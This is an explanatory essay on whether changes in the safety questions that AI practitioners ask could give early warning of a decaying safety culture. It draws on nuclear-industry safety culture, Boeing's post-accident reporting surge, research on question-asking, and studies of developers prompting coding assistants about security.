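# Can changes in the questions AI practitioners ask give early warning about safety culture?

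## Safety culture, leading indicators and what a question log records

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organization's everyday work. The idea comes from nuclear power, and regulators, consultants and researchers have since applied it to rail, oil and gas, hospitals and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Nobody can observe a safety culture directly, so people have to infer whether it is improving or decaying from evidence such as surveys, audits or accident records. People who build AI systems also leave a large written record of the questions they ask help desks, internal review teams, public forums and coding assistants. If those questions change when the culture changes, and before anything goes wrong, the record could give early warning.

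Suppose engineers at an AI company consult a review team before they release a product. The team receives 40 questions about safety in one quarter and 80 in the next. The head of the team must decide what to tell the executives about the increase.

A rise in the number of safety questions at an AI company could have several causes. Staff may have become more concerned about the harm their work could do. They may also know less on average, because the company hired dozens of new engineers who are asking things their predecessors knew. A new rule may require a safety question on every launch form, or the company may have shipped twice as many products, each with the usual number of questions. The review team may have advertised its help desk at a company meeting. Or a chatbot may have given a customer dangerous advice last month, and staff are asking about it.

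A rise in questions would be a good sign about the culture if people had become more concerned, and a bad sign if they knew less, though they would at least be asking instead of guessing. The rule, the extra products and the advertising could each double the number of questions without changing anyone's habits. A rush of questions after an incident comes too late to warn of it.

In January 2024 a cabin panel blew out of a new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. In the first two months of that year, submissions to Boeing's speak-up channel (a hotline, reporting system or named person to whom staff can bring questions and concerns) rose by more than 500% over the same months of 2023. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) called the increase "a sign of progress toward a robust reporting culture". That may be right, but the company had also redoubled its efforts to get employees to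 use the channel. Reuters' *Boeing sees six-fold rise in employee concerns on product safety, quality* (2024) also noted that in February an expert panel had found a "disconnect" on safety culture between senior management and employees.

Reports rose by 220% over the whole of 2024, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). If the 2023 reports arrived evenly through the year, the monthly rate was roughly two and a half times the 2023 rate in the last ten months of 2024, compared with six times in January and February. Much of the surge therefore subsided, as one would expect of a reaction to an accident and a campaign, but some of it lasted. The lasting increase is hard to interpret because Boeing changed the reporting tool in the same period, after employees asked for more confidentiality.

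### From Chernobyl to a definition

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The group expanded on the term in 1988 but left its meaning open and gave little guidance on how to assess it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known to specialists as INSAG-4, was meant to fill these gaps. It defines safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get the attention their significance warrants.

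Taken literally, that definition describes an ideal that few organizations would meet. Most people have since used the term more loosely, for something that every organization has in better or worse condition, and a safety culture can decay only in this looser sense.

INSAG conceded that personal dedication and "safety thinking" are intangible, but argued that such attitudes lead to tangible signs, which an assessor can use to test the attitudes themselves. A question log would have to support the same inference. INSAG came close to proposing such a log. Its signs of a good plant include retraining for control room staff that takes account of the questions they have raised, and its appendix suggests checking whether staff use the mechanisms for reporting safety shortcomings, including when no harm is apparent. However, INSAG meant the appendix to prompt self-examination and warned against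 treating it as a yes-or-no checklist.

INSAG-4 also emphasized the "questioning attitude", the nuclear industry's term for the habit of challenging assumptions and stopping when unsure. It listed eleven questions that a worker with this attitude asks before any safety-related task, including "Do I have the necessary knowledge to proceed?", "Are there any unusual circumstances?" and "What can go wrong?"

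Workers put these questions to themselves, and most never reach anybody else. A log records only the questions they cannot answer alone, a situation covered by another item on the list: "Do I need any assistance?" INSAG added that trained staff go through the questions almost automatically for routine tasks and more deliberately for novel work. A team moving from familiar to unfamiliar work will therefore probably ask more, whatever the state of its culture.

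### Climate, and whether culture is a thing one can adjust

Safety climate is what employees say, at one moment and usually in a survey, about the priority their workplace gives to safety. In *Perspectives on safety culture*, the psychologists Glendon and Stanton (2000) placed it within a model of culture with three levels: observable behaviour at the surface, attitudes and perceptions in the middle, and core values at the bottom. To study core values, an investigator probably needs to live among the people concerned. Questionnaires give a snapshot of the middle level. As a rule of thumb, Glendon and Stanton suggested that a study using only a questionnaire measures climate.

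Asking questions at work is behaviour, so a question log records the surface of a safety culture. It goes no deeper than a survey, but it runs continuously and does not depend on what people tell a surveyor. Somebody still has to infer people's attitudes from the behaviour it records.

How much a question log can reveal about safety culture depends partly on an old dispute over whether culture is something an organization has or something it is. On the first view, which Glendon and Stanton call functionalist, managers can analyze a culture, measure it and adjust it to serve the organization's goals. On the second, which they call interpretive, culture emerges from everyone in the organization and they make sense of their work through it, so attempts to engineer it quickly are likely to fail. If the functionalist view is right, a question log might measure safety culture directly. On the interpretive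 view, the same question can mean different things in two teams, so someone who knows both teams has to interpret the counts.

The sociologist Hopkins (2018), in *The Use and Abuse of "Culture"*, thinks this opposition confuses what culture is with where it comes from. He defines culture as a group's collective practices, "the way we do things around here", and says some practices come from management while others grow up among the workers. If everyone at a site wears a hard hat but nobody wears a harness at height, despite a rule requiring both, management probably established the first practice and the second probably developed among the workers. Hopkins would drop the term "safety culture" because he finds it hopelessly confusing. His point that culture always belongs to a particular group is more useful for question logs, because a company-wide average can stay flat while one team gets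 better and another gets worse.

Le Coze (2019), in *How safety culture can make us think*, arranged positions on safety culture since the mid-2000s from outright rejection to enthusiasm. The enthusiasts promote "maturity" ladders that grade companies from bad to good. The dispute has now reached AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of leading AI developers, draws on such a ladder, which runs from "pathological" cultures of blame and denial up to "generative" ones. It recommends that auditors look beyond written policies and judge whether a company actively looks for hidden weaknesses.

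Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) are much warier in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of model performance.) Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system that can be installed. In their account, culture affects which safety actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but it doesn't ensure that anyone takes them. Permission to raise a concern therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned about launching in the cold, but pressure at both NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Someone reading a log of safety concerns from those months could have concluded that the safety culture was fairly healthy.

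This objection is serious if a question log is used on its own to measure safety culture, but weaker if a change in the questions prompts somebody to find out what is happening in a team.

### Leading indicators and the willingness to ask

A lagging indicator records harm or failure after it has happened. INSAG-4's examples from nuclear plants include unplanned shutdowns, radiation exposure and the number and severity of significant events. A leading indicator changes before the outcome it is meant to warn of. The Centre for Work Health and Safety, a government body in New South Wales, calls safety climate a leading indicator because a survey can show where to direct improvements ahead of time.

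A measure isn't known to be a leading indicator until someone has checked that it changes before the outcome it is meant to predict. A backlog of unfinished repairs, for example, could come before accidents or build up because of them. Changes in the questions AI practitioners ask could likewise come before safety problems or result from them.

Whether people ask questions at all depends on psychological safety. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) introduced this as a shared belief that the team "is safe for interpersonal risk taking", meaning that people will not be punished for asking, admitting error or objecting. The term does not directly concern product safety. A questioning attitude leads someone to notice a problem, and psychological safety lets them mention it. If people notice problems but are afraid to speak, their question log will look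 much like that of a team with no problems to mention. A fall in safety questions is therefore at least as hard to interpret as a rise.

### The logs and their readers

A question log is any dated record of what practitioners asked, whom they asked, and how they worded it. AI developers and the people around them produce at least five kinds.

| Log | What it holds | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
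| Public forum posts | Questions to strangers, often under a username | Anyone |
| Help-desk tickets | Requests about tools, access and company policy | Support staff and their managers |
| Requests to review teams | Questions to a gatekeeper, a person or body whose approval a request needs | Reviewers, the requesting team, senior management |
| Prompts to coding assistants | Questions typed in the middle of the work | The assistant's supplier and the employer, depending on contract and settings |
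| Speak-up reports | Concerns and suspected violations, sometimes anonymous | A designated officer, sometimes the board |

Outsiders can read only the forums, where it is often unclear who employs the person asking. The other four are closer to the work, and companies seldom open them to outsiders. It can be hard even to find out whether a channel exists. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared leading companies' published safety frameworks. It found that Anthropic described anonymous channels for reporting breaches of its policy to a responsible officer and the board, and that OpenAI described a policy of tracking and investigating each report. The frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned no internal reporting mechanism.

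*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on similar documents, and eight of them got 10% or less on risk culture. These scores only cover what companies wrote down, so a company could score badly even if its engineers often ask about safety, or score well even if they rarely do.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models, gives examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture. One is that "internal reporting channels are actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately". A count of questions can help show whether staff use the channels, but an assessor also needs to know what happened after each question to judge whether the developer acts on reports appropriately.

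### What to count

The simplest measure that allows for a growing company is the safety share, the fraction of all questions in a log, over a given period, that concern safety:

safety share = safety questions in the period ÷ all questions in the period

Suppose the 40 safety questions in the invented case came from a total of 400 questions, a share of 10%. If the next quarter's 80 came from a total of 800, the share is still 10% and the company has just got busier. If they came from 400, the share has doubled to 20%. But the share would also reach 20% if safety questions stayed at 40 while the total fell to 200, say because engineers had begun taking their routine questions to a chatbot. This is a composition effect, in which the share changes because different people are asking or different kinds of question reach the log, even though nobody's behaviour towards safety has changed.

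Before interpreting a change in the log, someone has to decide what counts as a safety question. "Does the content filter slow the model down?" mentions a safety feature but is about speed. A keyword search would probably include it, but a careful reader might not, and changing the rule would change the share of safety questions even if the questions themselves stayed the same. Small counts are also hard to interpret. If questions arrive independently, a rise from 40 to 80 is far larger than chance would normally produce, while a rise from 4 to 8 in a single team is well within ordinary fluctuation. Real questions come in bursts, since one alarming news story can prompt a dozen, so the counts fluctuate even more than they would if questions were independent.

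The safety share also captures only one of four ways in which questions can shift: topic, volume, timing within a project, and who asks. It measures topic, but only coarsely, because it groups questions about privacy with questions about biological weapons. If a team asks half as many questions of every kind, its share stays the same, even though people may have stopped asking for a reason. The share also doesn't reflect timing. Asking "What could go wrong with this?" at the design stage leaves room to change the design, while the same question on the day before launch may be a request for sign-off. Finally, the share doesn't show who asks. Eighty questions from four worried people give the same count and share as eighty questions from sixty people, even though the two companies are very different.

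### Four tests for an early warning

A shift of any of these kinds would be useful as an early warning only if it passed four tests.

The indicator has to track safety culture. In the invented case, this means ruling out the new rule, the extra products, the advertising, the new staff and the incident as explanations, or at least measuring them. A correlation with a safety climate survey would be some support, though the same news could have affected both.

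A leading indicator has to change before outcomes do, early enough for someone to act. Boeing's surge came after the January accident, so it could not have warned of that accident, though it may have indicated something about the months that followed.

To be useful as an early warning, a question log must add to what managers already know from surveys, incident counts and their own observations. If a log shows in June what a survey showed in April, nobody needs the log, however well the two agree. A fair test compares forecasts made with the existing information to forecasts made with that information plus the questions.

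An indicator must also stay informative once it is in use. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for moving it. Hopkins describes a railway whose senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day and whose drivers faced sanctions for running late. The trains ran on time, partly because drivers sped, and investigators found this to be one of the causes of a fatal accident near Sydney in 1999. The punctuality figures were at least accurate. Safety questions are far easier to produce than punctual trains, and an engineer who knows the company is counting them can type one without having any doubts about safety.

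## Why a question might reveal something about the workplace

An engineer who is unsure whether a training dataset contains medical records can ask the privacy team, look for the answer herself, guess, or carry on without finding out. Asking is often the slowest option, because she has to write a ticket and wait for a reply, and an unwelcome reply may delay her launch. Everyone who reads the ticket will also see that she didn't know.

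Organizational psychologists call this kind of behaviour help-seeking or employee voice. Help-seeking means asking someone else for something one needs to do the work. Employee voice means raising a problem, an idea or an objection with people who may not want to hear it. Researchers in both fields treat speaking as a choice people make after weighing the risks to themselves. Many safety questions are both help-seeking and voice. Someone who asks "Has anyone tested this on teenagers?" is requesting information and also hinting that somebody should have done the testing.

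If people ask only when they expect the answer to be worth the trouble, a rise in safety questions could mean that they care more about the answers or that asking has become easier. Asking can become easier because the culture has changed, as when managers stop humiliating people for it, or without any change in culture, as when the company adds a chat window to the help-desk page.

Raising a concern can have severe consequences for the person who does it. In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement on workers' freedom to raise safety concerns. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language* (2014), it did so after whistleblowers at the Millstone nuclear plant suffered retaliation. Power Magazine explains that people in the industry speak of a "chilling effect" when staff believe that somebody is suppressing or discouraging concerns. Millstone was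 an extreme case, though, and an engineer who asks how to configure a content filter runs no such risk. Questions therefore differ in how much they reveal. A junior engineer who asks a director, under her own name, about something that could delay a launch gives much stronger evidence that people feel able to speak than an anonymous query about a setting does.

Questions may also follow whatever managers pay attention to. The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein described three levels of culture, similar to Glendon and Stanton's, and called the visible level artefacts. According to *Unobtrusive Indicators of Culture for Organizations* (Reader, Gillespie and colleagues, 2020), these include language, procedures and rituals. Schein held that leaders shape a culture largely through the priorities they state and reinforce. If a director opens every review with the same topic, such as the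 launch date or the failed tests, people will come with questions about that topic.

On this account, a question log indirectly reflects managers' attention. It could therefore give early warning, because staff could notice within weeks that their director had lost interest in the failed tests, long before any accident. But some safety questions would then show only what people think the director wants to hear. Questions are artefacts in Schein's sense, and he regarded artefacts as ambiguous.

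### Knowing enough to ask

An engineer may also stay silent because they know too little to have a doubt. In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, Miyake and Norman (1978) describe a research seminar on computing that was meant for beginners, but where the beginners asked very little and more expert programmers came to dominate the discussion. This led them to propose that the number of questions follows an inverted U. People ask the most questions when their knowledge roughly matches the level of the material, and few when the material is far beyond them or they already know it.

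To test this, they recruited 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors. Half of them first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a simple editor. Everyone then read a manual for a different editor, one or two sentences at a time, and spoke aloud every question and thought that came to mind. Some had an easy manual, which used plain language and began with concrete examples. The others had a hard one, which was technical and began with abstract concepts. The experimenter never answered. Fifteen people in each of the four groups produced these average numbers of questions:

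| | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| Trained | 6.5 | 19.1 |

With the easy manual, the novices asked about three times as many questions as the trained readers. With the hard manual the order reversed.

The paper's results support a weaker claim than its title, though Norman later wrote that anyone who has read the title has no need to read the paper. Novices with the hard manual still asked an average of 16 questions each, about three fewer than the trained readers. Individuals typically differed from their group's average by ten questions, so chance could easily have produced the gap. The difference became statistically significant only after Miyake and Norman adjusted for how talkative each person was, using the number of questions that person had asked while learning an unfamiliar board game. The adjustment is reasonable, but the evidence that training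 reduces questions about easy material is much stronger than the evidence that ignorance suppresses questions about hard material. The experiment also tested only two levels of knowledge, so the full curve is an inference.

Nobody in the experiment had anything to lose by asking questions, since no boss was listening and no reply came. That makes it a fairly clean test of how knowledge alone affects the questions people ask. The trained readers also asked three times as many questions with the hard manual as with the easy one. They had the same training and presumably much the same attitudes, so the difficulty of the material alone could account for the difference.

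Novices with the hard manual also turned back to earlier pages about twice as often as novices with the easy one. Miyake and Norman took this to mean that these novices were trying to follow the text but did not know what to ask. At a company, similar confusion might show up as repeated visits to a documentation page while the help desk gets few questions. This would be a rough sign at best, because trained readers of the hard manual turned back even more often.

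### Three teams with different training

Suppose three teams at an AI company each run into 100 situations in a quarter that call for some thought about safety. All three are equally willing to ask questions, and each asks about every problem it notices but can't settle alone.

| Team | Notices | Settles alone | Asks about | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| Some training | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
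| Full training | 95 | 85 | 10 | 5 |

Engineers on an untrained team don't know that a language model can repeat private text from its training data, so nobody asks whether theirs does. After some training, they know this can happen but not how to test for it, and they send the review team many questions. With full training, they run the test themselves and ask only about the occasional result they can't explain.

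The untrained and fully trained teams log almost the same number of questions, 9 and 10, although the untrained team misses 90 problems and the trained team misses 5. If the untrained team completes the training, the number of questions it asks will first quadruple and then fall back to about where it began, while the team's work gets steadily safer.

A little algebra gives the same shape. Let *k*, between 0 and 1, stand for a team's competence, and suppose that *k* is both the chance that the team notices a problem and the chance that it can settle a problem it has noticed. The expected number of questions from *N* situations is then

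questions = *N* × *k* × (1 − *k*)

The result is zero when *k* is 0 or 1 and highest when *k* is 0.5. With 100 situations, a team that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 goes from 16 questions to 24, while a team that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 goes from 24 to 16. These changes reverse when *k* falls, so a highly competent team that loses its most experienced people will ask more questions.

Fear can also reduce the number of questions. If a new manager makes the partly trained team half as willing to ask, its 40 questions become 20, the same number it would ask if it were well on its way to full training. A rise or fall in safety questions therefore has no fixed meaning. Edmondson found a similar problem in hospitals, where better-led teams had more recorded medication errors.

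Miyake and Norman counted how many questions contained a guess at the answer, such as "Is NED a person?" instead of "What does NED stand for?" (NED was the editor). They regarded such guesses as a sign that the reader was actively building an understanding. With the hard manual, though, novices made about as many guesses as trained readers (7.5 against 7.2), so this feature of the wording did not show who had the training.

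Timing and staff records are a better way to tell whether people are asking fewer safety questions because they have learned more. Competence usually changes slowly, and for reasons a company knows about, such as a training course or new staff. If a team's safety questions halve in a fortnight, with the same people doing the same work, learning is an unlikely explanation. Comparing people with similar experience would also remove much of the uncertainty. If engineers in their third year start asking less while new recruits ask as much as ever, training can't easily explain the drop.

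### What nuclear assessors look for

The nuclear industry has spent longer than any other trying to describe a questioning attitude in terms that an observer can check. The NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, used to have separate vocabularies for safety culture. They agreed on a shared list of ten traits in a series of public workshops that ended in January 2013. Questioning attitude is one of the ten. In the NRC's version, people with this trait "avoid complacency and continuously challenge existing conditions and activities" to find discrepancies that might lead to error. The trait has four attributes:

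- People understand that nuclear technology is complex and can fail in unpredictable ways.
- They stop when they meet uncertain conditions, and evaluate the risk before going on.
- They challenge assumptions and offer opposing views when something seems wrong.
- They plan for mistakes and hidden problems even when they expect success.

Much of the questioning in the NRC's examples would never reach a log, like most of the questions on INSAG-4's list, because only a few of the examples involve asking someone else a question. In one, workers ask about the basis of management decisions that seem contrary to nuclear safety. In another, executives ask probing questions about anomalies in the plant. The example about executives is relevant to AI companies too, because a log of help-desk tickets would contain few questions from executives.

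The workshop panels chose these traits by sorting terms and reaching agreement, so the list reflects experienced judgement rather than a test of which behaviours precede accidents. The NRC's *Trait Talk*, a leaflet on the questioning attitude, cautions that the traits "were not developed to be used for inspection purposes". NRC inspectors still organize their safety culture assessments around the traits.

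The NRC explains how to do this in a 2025 guide for assessors who visit plants with serious performance problems. The assessors sit in on meetings and jobs with a checklist, and record whether anyone challenged the leader's assumptions or raised a concern about going ahead. If someone raised a concern, they record whether the group dealt with it before starting. They also note whether a subordinate asked a superior any questions, whether the superior answered, and whether trainees seem hesitant to ask. Assessors look at what managers say too, including how often their emails emphasize production and how often safety.

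The guide suggests that interviewers ask plant staff to describe "any unexplainable change in the number or nature of issues" that employees have entered in the plant's system for reporting and fixing problems. This is very close to the idea of a question log. The prompt covers both rises and falls, and it excludes changes that staff can explain. An AI company could treat its question log the same way, by ruling out changes caused by a new form, new recruits or an advertising campaign and investigating the rest.

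The NRC requires at least two assessors to examine each trait independently, using at least two methods. When observation is the main method, they plan for at least 25 observations in a week. According to the guide, people may behave differently or avoid sensitive topics when an observer is present.

INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) advises leaders to measure safety culture often and to focus on trends rather than absolute values. This is sensible, since nobody knows how many questions people at a healthy plant should ask. But the curve in Miyake and Norman's theory makes trends ambiguous too, unless leaders know how competent their staff are and how hard the work has become.

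### Reading culture from existing records

A written log needs no observer in the room. Organizational researchers use the term "unobtrusive indicator" for a measure of culture taken from records made for another purpose, without questioning employees. Reader and colleagues reviewed research using such indicators published up to the end of 2017. Of 2,060 empirical studies of organizational culture, only 35 qualified. Most of the rest had used surveys or interviews. The 35 articles contained 135 separate indicators from 16 kinds of data.

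The indicators fell into two main groups. Textual indicators use the language in annual reports, emails or employees' online reviews. For example, a researcher might count words related to honesty and compare companies. With indicators of organizational practice, researchers infer what managers value from what the company does, such as how it pays its executives or how good its financial controls are. A question log belongs partly to both groups, because the questions are text and asking them is a practice.

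Reader and colleagues then assessed how well each indicator measured what its users said it did. They first excluded 54 of the 135 because they did not reflect the values of an identifiable group. Lawsuits against a company, for instance, may reveal more about the people suing it than about the company. They rated 12 of the remaining 81 as good, because somebody had shown both that the measurement was sound and that it tracked a separate outcome. Another 52 were promising, with evidence of one or the other, and 17 had little evidence of either. Indicators drawn from text, such as online reviews, annual reports and emails, did better than those based on practices, with 82% rated good or promising.

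These results are encouraging for the general method but much less so for safety. All 12 good indicators concerned attention to results, collaboration and support for staff, or attention to customers. Reader and colleagues classified the indicators using two general models of culture, neither of which has a category for safety. The closest category is probably integrity, which covers ethical conduct. It had 38 indicators, more than any other category, but none were good.

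Word counts also have the more basic weakness that they don't show why a word was used. Employees may mention ethics in an online review because their company behaves well or because they have seen fraud, and both kinds of mention raise the count equally. Reader and colleagues suggest checking whether a term appears under "pros" or "cons", which many review sites put in separate boxes, or whether the words around it are positive or negative. Help-desk tickets have no such boxes. Most questions are also neutral in tone, so sentiment analysis would probably help less with them than with reviews.

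Even a well-built indicator may predict different outcomes in the short and long term. Popadak (2013), one of the studies in the review, analyzed 1.8 million employee reviews and found that language about results was associated with a rise in a company's value in the short term and a fall in the long term. Someone who checked such an indicator against the next quarter's figures would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the following years.

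Two members of the team later tried to combine many indicators into one instrument. In *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture*, Reader and Gillespie (2022) applied 83 indicators from seven sources to 312 large European companies to measure eight dimensions of culture, including integrity and governance. The indicators distinguished between companies and between industries, but only one dimension, customer focus, was related to return on capital, the financial outcome they examined. If each of the eight dimensions had a 5% chance of showing a link by luck, at least one would do so about a third of the time.

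Reader and Gillespie also failed to obtain a coherent set of reliable dimensions, because the indicators clustered by source. For example, integrity scores from employees' reviews tended to correlate with other scores from those reviews, not with integrity scores from other records. They think this probably happened because each source reflects different people, such as employees or managers, who experience the company differently. An AI company should expect its help-desk tickets, review requests and coding prompts to differ in the same way. If the safety share rises in one log and falls in another, both logs may be accurate.

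Unobtrusive indicators have advantages over self-report. Researchers can apply them to years of old records and to thousands of companies that would never let them run a survey. People wrote the records for other reasons, so they weren't trying to please a researcher. Reader and colleagues argue that the indicators may matter most where a culture has deep-seated problems, since staff who have come to see risk-taking as normal won't report it as a fault. But they don't see them as a replacement for surveys, which let researchers sample chosen teams and ask about values directly. They also note that, in the studies they reviewed, researchers rarely obtained consent from the people whose words they used. Consent matters more for an engineer's private prompts to a coding assistant than for a published annual report.

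### Ten million emails

Internal emails are more like a question log than annual reports are, because employees write them to one another as they work. Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, analyzed the language of 10.24 million internal emails from a mid-sized technology company to estimate how well each employee fitted its culture each month. These estimates predicted how far people advanced. Newcomers who adapted quickly were less likely to leave involuntarily, though no less likely to leave by choice.

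This is good evidence that changes in workplace language can carry information about later events, and that a computer can extract it without anyone filling in a form. But newcomers may simply learn which words their colleagues approve of. In *Alignment at Work*, Doyle and colleagues (2017), again using several years of corporate email, estimated how far each person's word use influenced other people's. They used the pattern to try to distinguish people who had internalized the group's norms from those who were regulating how they came across. Patterns from the first six months of employment helped predict who would later leave, especially involuntarily. The same distinction matters for safety questions, because an engineer can pick up the vocabulary of risk from her colleagues without becoming more worried about risk.

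Neither study measured whether a culture was good. Srivastava and colleagues measured fit, and in a company where everybody jokes about the safety team, a newcomer who soon joined in would fit well. The outcomes they studied were also individual careers, and 135 of the 601 employees in their data left involuntarily. Few AI companies will have nearly that many serious safety failures to compare with their question logs. They would have to test the logs against more common events, such as failed pre-launch checks or releases that engineers had to withdraw.

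## Experiments on whether people who ask about safety work more safely

Software security is the best-studied stand-in for the link between asking about safety and working safely. Security flaws in ordinary software are far more common than serious failures at AI companies, and researchers can inspect both what a programmer asked and the code that followed. The studies examine how individual programmers, many of them freelancers hired for a few hours, protect software against attackers. They do not measure an organization's culture or the safety of AI systems.

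### Two deliberate questions from 44 developers

For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 professional developers through a freelancing site and gave each of them two Java programming tasks. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, a standard that gives a program access to an account without revealing the password. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and the other without AI. All of them knew that the researchers would judge whether the code was secure as well as whether it worked.

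With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the Gmail task working, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Copilot made no significant difference to security, and none of the programs the researchers assessed was fully secure. On the connection task, for example, every developer left out the check that the server's certificate matches the server's name, so an attacker could have intercepted the traffic.

The researchers also read what the developers had typed to Copilot. Seven of the 44 had mentioned security, and a keyword search would have counted all seven, but five of them had copied the words from the task description.

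The other two raised security deliberately, and both rated their familiarity with it as high. One told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer still contained code that would trust any certificate, and Copilot replaced it only after the developer asked it to double-check. The other finished the Gmail task, asked for a security review, got several recommendations and left without fixing anything.

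Two people are too few to show whether those who ask write safer code, and every program had flaws, so there was no secure group to compare them with. A follow-up test is more informative. Mousavi and colleagues added the prompt "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices" to the end of each of the 38 chat sessions they still had. On the connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard and 42% of the missing name checks. On the Gmail task, it recommended protecting stored secrets but overlooked three other flaws that every program had.

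One more question would therefore have removed some of the flaws if the developers had used the answer. The correction rates are out of date because this version of Copilot ran on GPT-4o, and current models are far stronger. The developers' choice of prompts probably depends less on the model.

The developers also misjudged their own code. After each task, they rated their agreement that they had solved it securely, and they disagreed in only 11 of 88 ratings. People who wrongly believe their code is secure have little reason to ask about it, so a log with few security questions can result from misplaced confidence.

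### Knowing about a danger and not mentioning it

The three invented teams with different training asked about every problem they noticed but couldn't settle alone, whereas real engineers often don't ask. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched the 14 who had time do a coding task with Google's Gemini. The engineers could build a feature for updating user profiles, set up a new project, or fix a function that sometimes put uploaded files in the wrong user's folder. The task descriptions contained no explicit security requirements.

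None of the 14 participants put a security requirement in their first prompt, including engineers who had just described the relevant danger. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 12, but the abstract and the main results report none.) One engineer had told the interviewer that he always validates data from users before using it. He then chose the profile task, designed partly to test whether people would validate such data, and left security out of his first prompt.

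Two engineers later caught flaws that the task description hadn't mentioned. One read the generated code and, without asking a question, saw at once that any user could change anyone else's profile. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained, and learned about a kind of attack he hadn't thought of. Neither seniority nor experience with AI tools distinguished these two from the rest.

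Bappy and colleagues call the missing requirements a "prompting gap". They think coding assistants encourage people to describe what a program should do and leave security for review. That is plausible, but the other 12 engineers didn't catch the flaws in review either. The setting may also explain some of the missing requirements, since the sessions lasted an hour at most and nobody was going to use the code. One engineer said he was satisfied with the result but wouldn't have been in his actual job.

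Whatever the cause, the gap makes it hard to infer anything from silence. Silence suggests ignorance only if people who know about a danger ask about it much more often than people who don't. Suppose that 60 of 100 engineers know about a danger, one in ten of those 60 asks about it in a prompt, and none of the other 40 does. Of the 94 who stay silent, 54 know, or 57%, which is almost the same as the 60% one would have guessed without a prompt log. If nine in ten of the knowledgeable engineers asked, only 6 of the 46 silent ones would know, or 13%, and silence would be strong evidence of ignorance.

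A rate of one in ten is compatible with what Bappy and colleagues observed. Even if all 14 engineers knew about the dangers and each had a 19% chance of mentioning them, all 14 would stay silent about one time in twenty. When people mention known dangers this rarely, asking about them is better evidence that someone is aware than staying silent is that they are unaware. Even a question can be weak evidence, though, as it was for the five developers who copied their task description.

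What counts as a security question is also unclear here. An engineer who asks Gemini to stop files landing in the wrong folder is asking about a data leak, even if the prompt doesn't contain the word "security".

### What ChatGPT users asked

People in an experiment know they are being watched. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) instead analyzed real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of anonymized chats with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Of 837,989 conversations, 82,843 contained code written by ChatGPT. The researchers studied users' intentions only in English. Because many of WildChat's language labels were wrong, they removed the code and ran a language detector on the remaining text, which left 34,478 English conversations.

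To classify what each user wanted, the researchers gave a language model the user's words, without any code, and descriptions of categories such as bug fixing, code generation and secure coding. The model estimated how likely each category was, and they kept the most likely one, or all the top categories if several tied.

Only 21 opening queries were about secure coding, compared with 8,017 about bug fixing. An automated scanner flagged possible security flaws in the code from 1,214 of the English conversations, and users in those conversations sent six follow-up queries about secure coding.

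In some conversations, ChatGPT wrote code that relied on software packages that didn't exist. This is dangerous because an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name. None of the English-speaking users suspected that a package might be fake. They typically kept asking about the error messages, treating the security problem as a bug.

The classifier probably missed some security questions. For example, it may label a request for a login page that stores passwords safely only as code generation, though the request also concerns security. The paper also reports 8,017 opening queries each for bug fixing and code generation, which looks like a side effect of ties or a mistake. But the true number of security queries would have to be at least roughly ten times the reported 21 to reach even 1% of opening queries.

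If a company's engineers asked at a similar rate, about one query in a thousand, a team that started 2,000 coding chats in a quarter would ask two security questions, too few to detect a change in culture. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also couldn't tell what users did with the code afterwards, so their data cannot show whether the few who asked worked more safely.

Developers sometimes ask about security after an assistant brings it up. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) examined a separate collection of developers' chats and found 102 that mentioned security. ChatGPT had raised it unasked in 69 of these, and in 14 of the 69 the user then asked more about it. As developers move from forums to assistants, an update that makes an assistant mention security more often could increase security questions at every company that uses it.

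### Telling developers to think about security

A careful person may both ask more questions and write better code, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show that asking helps. To find out, researchers have to randomly choose which people to prompt to think about security.

*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Alena Naiakshina and her co-workers ran before AI assistants were common. They had 20 computer science students write code for registering users, and told half of them to store the passwords securely. The other half all stored the passwords as plain text, which anyone who stole the database could read. In a later study with freelancers, significantly fewer developers stored passwords securely when nobody had told them to.

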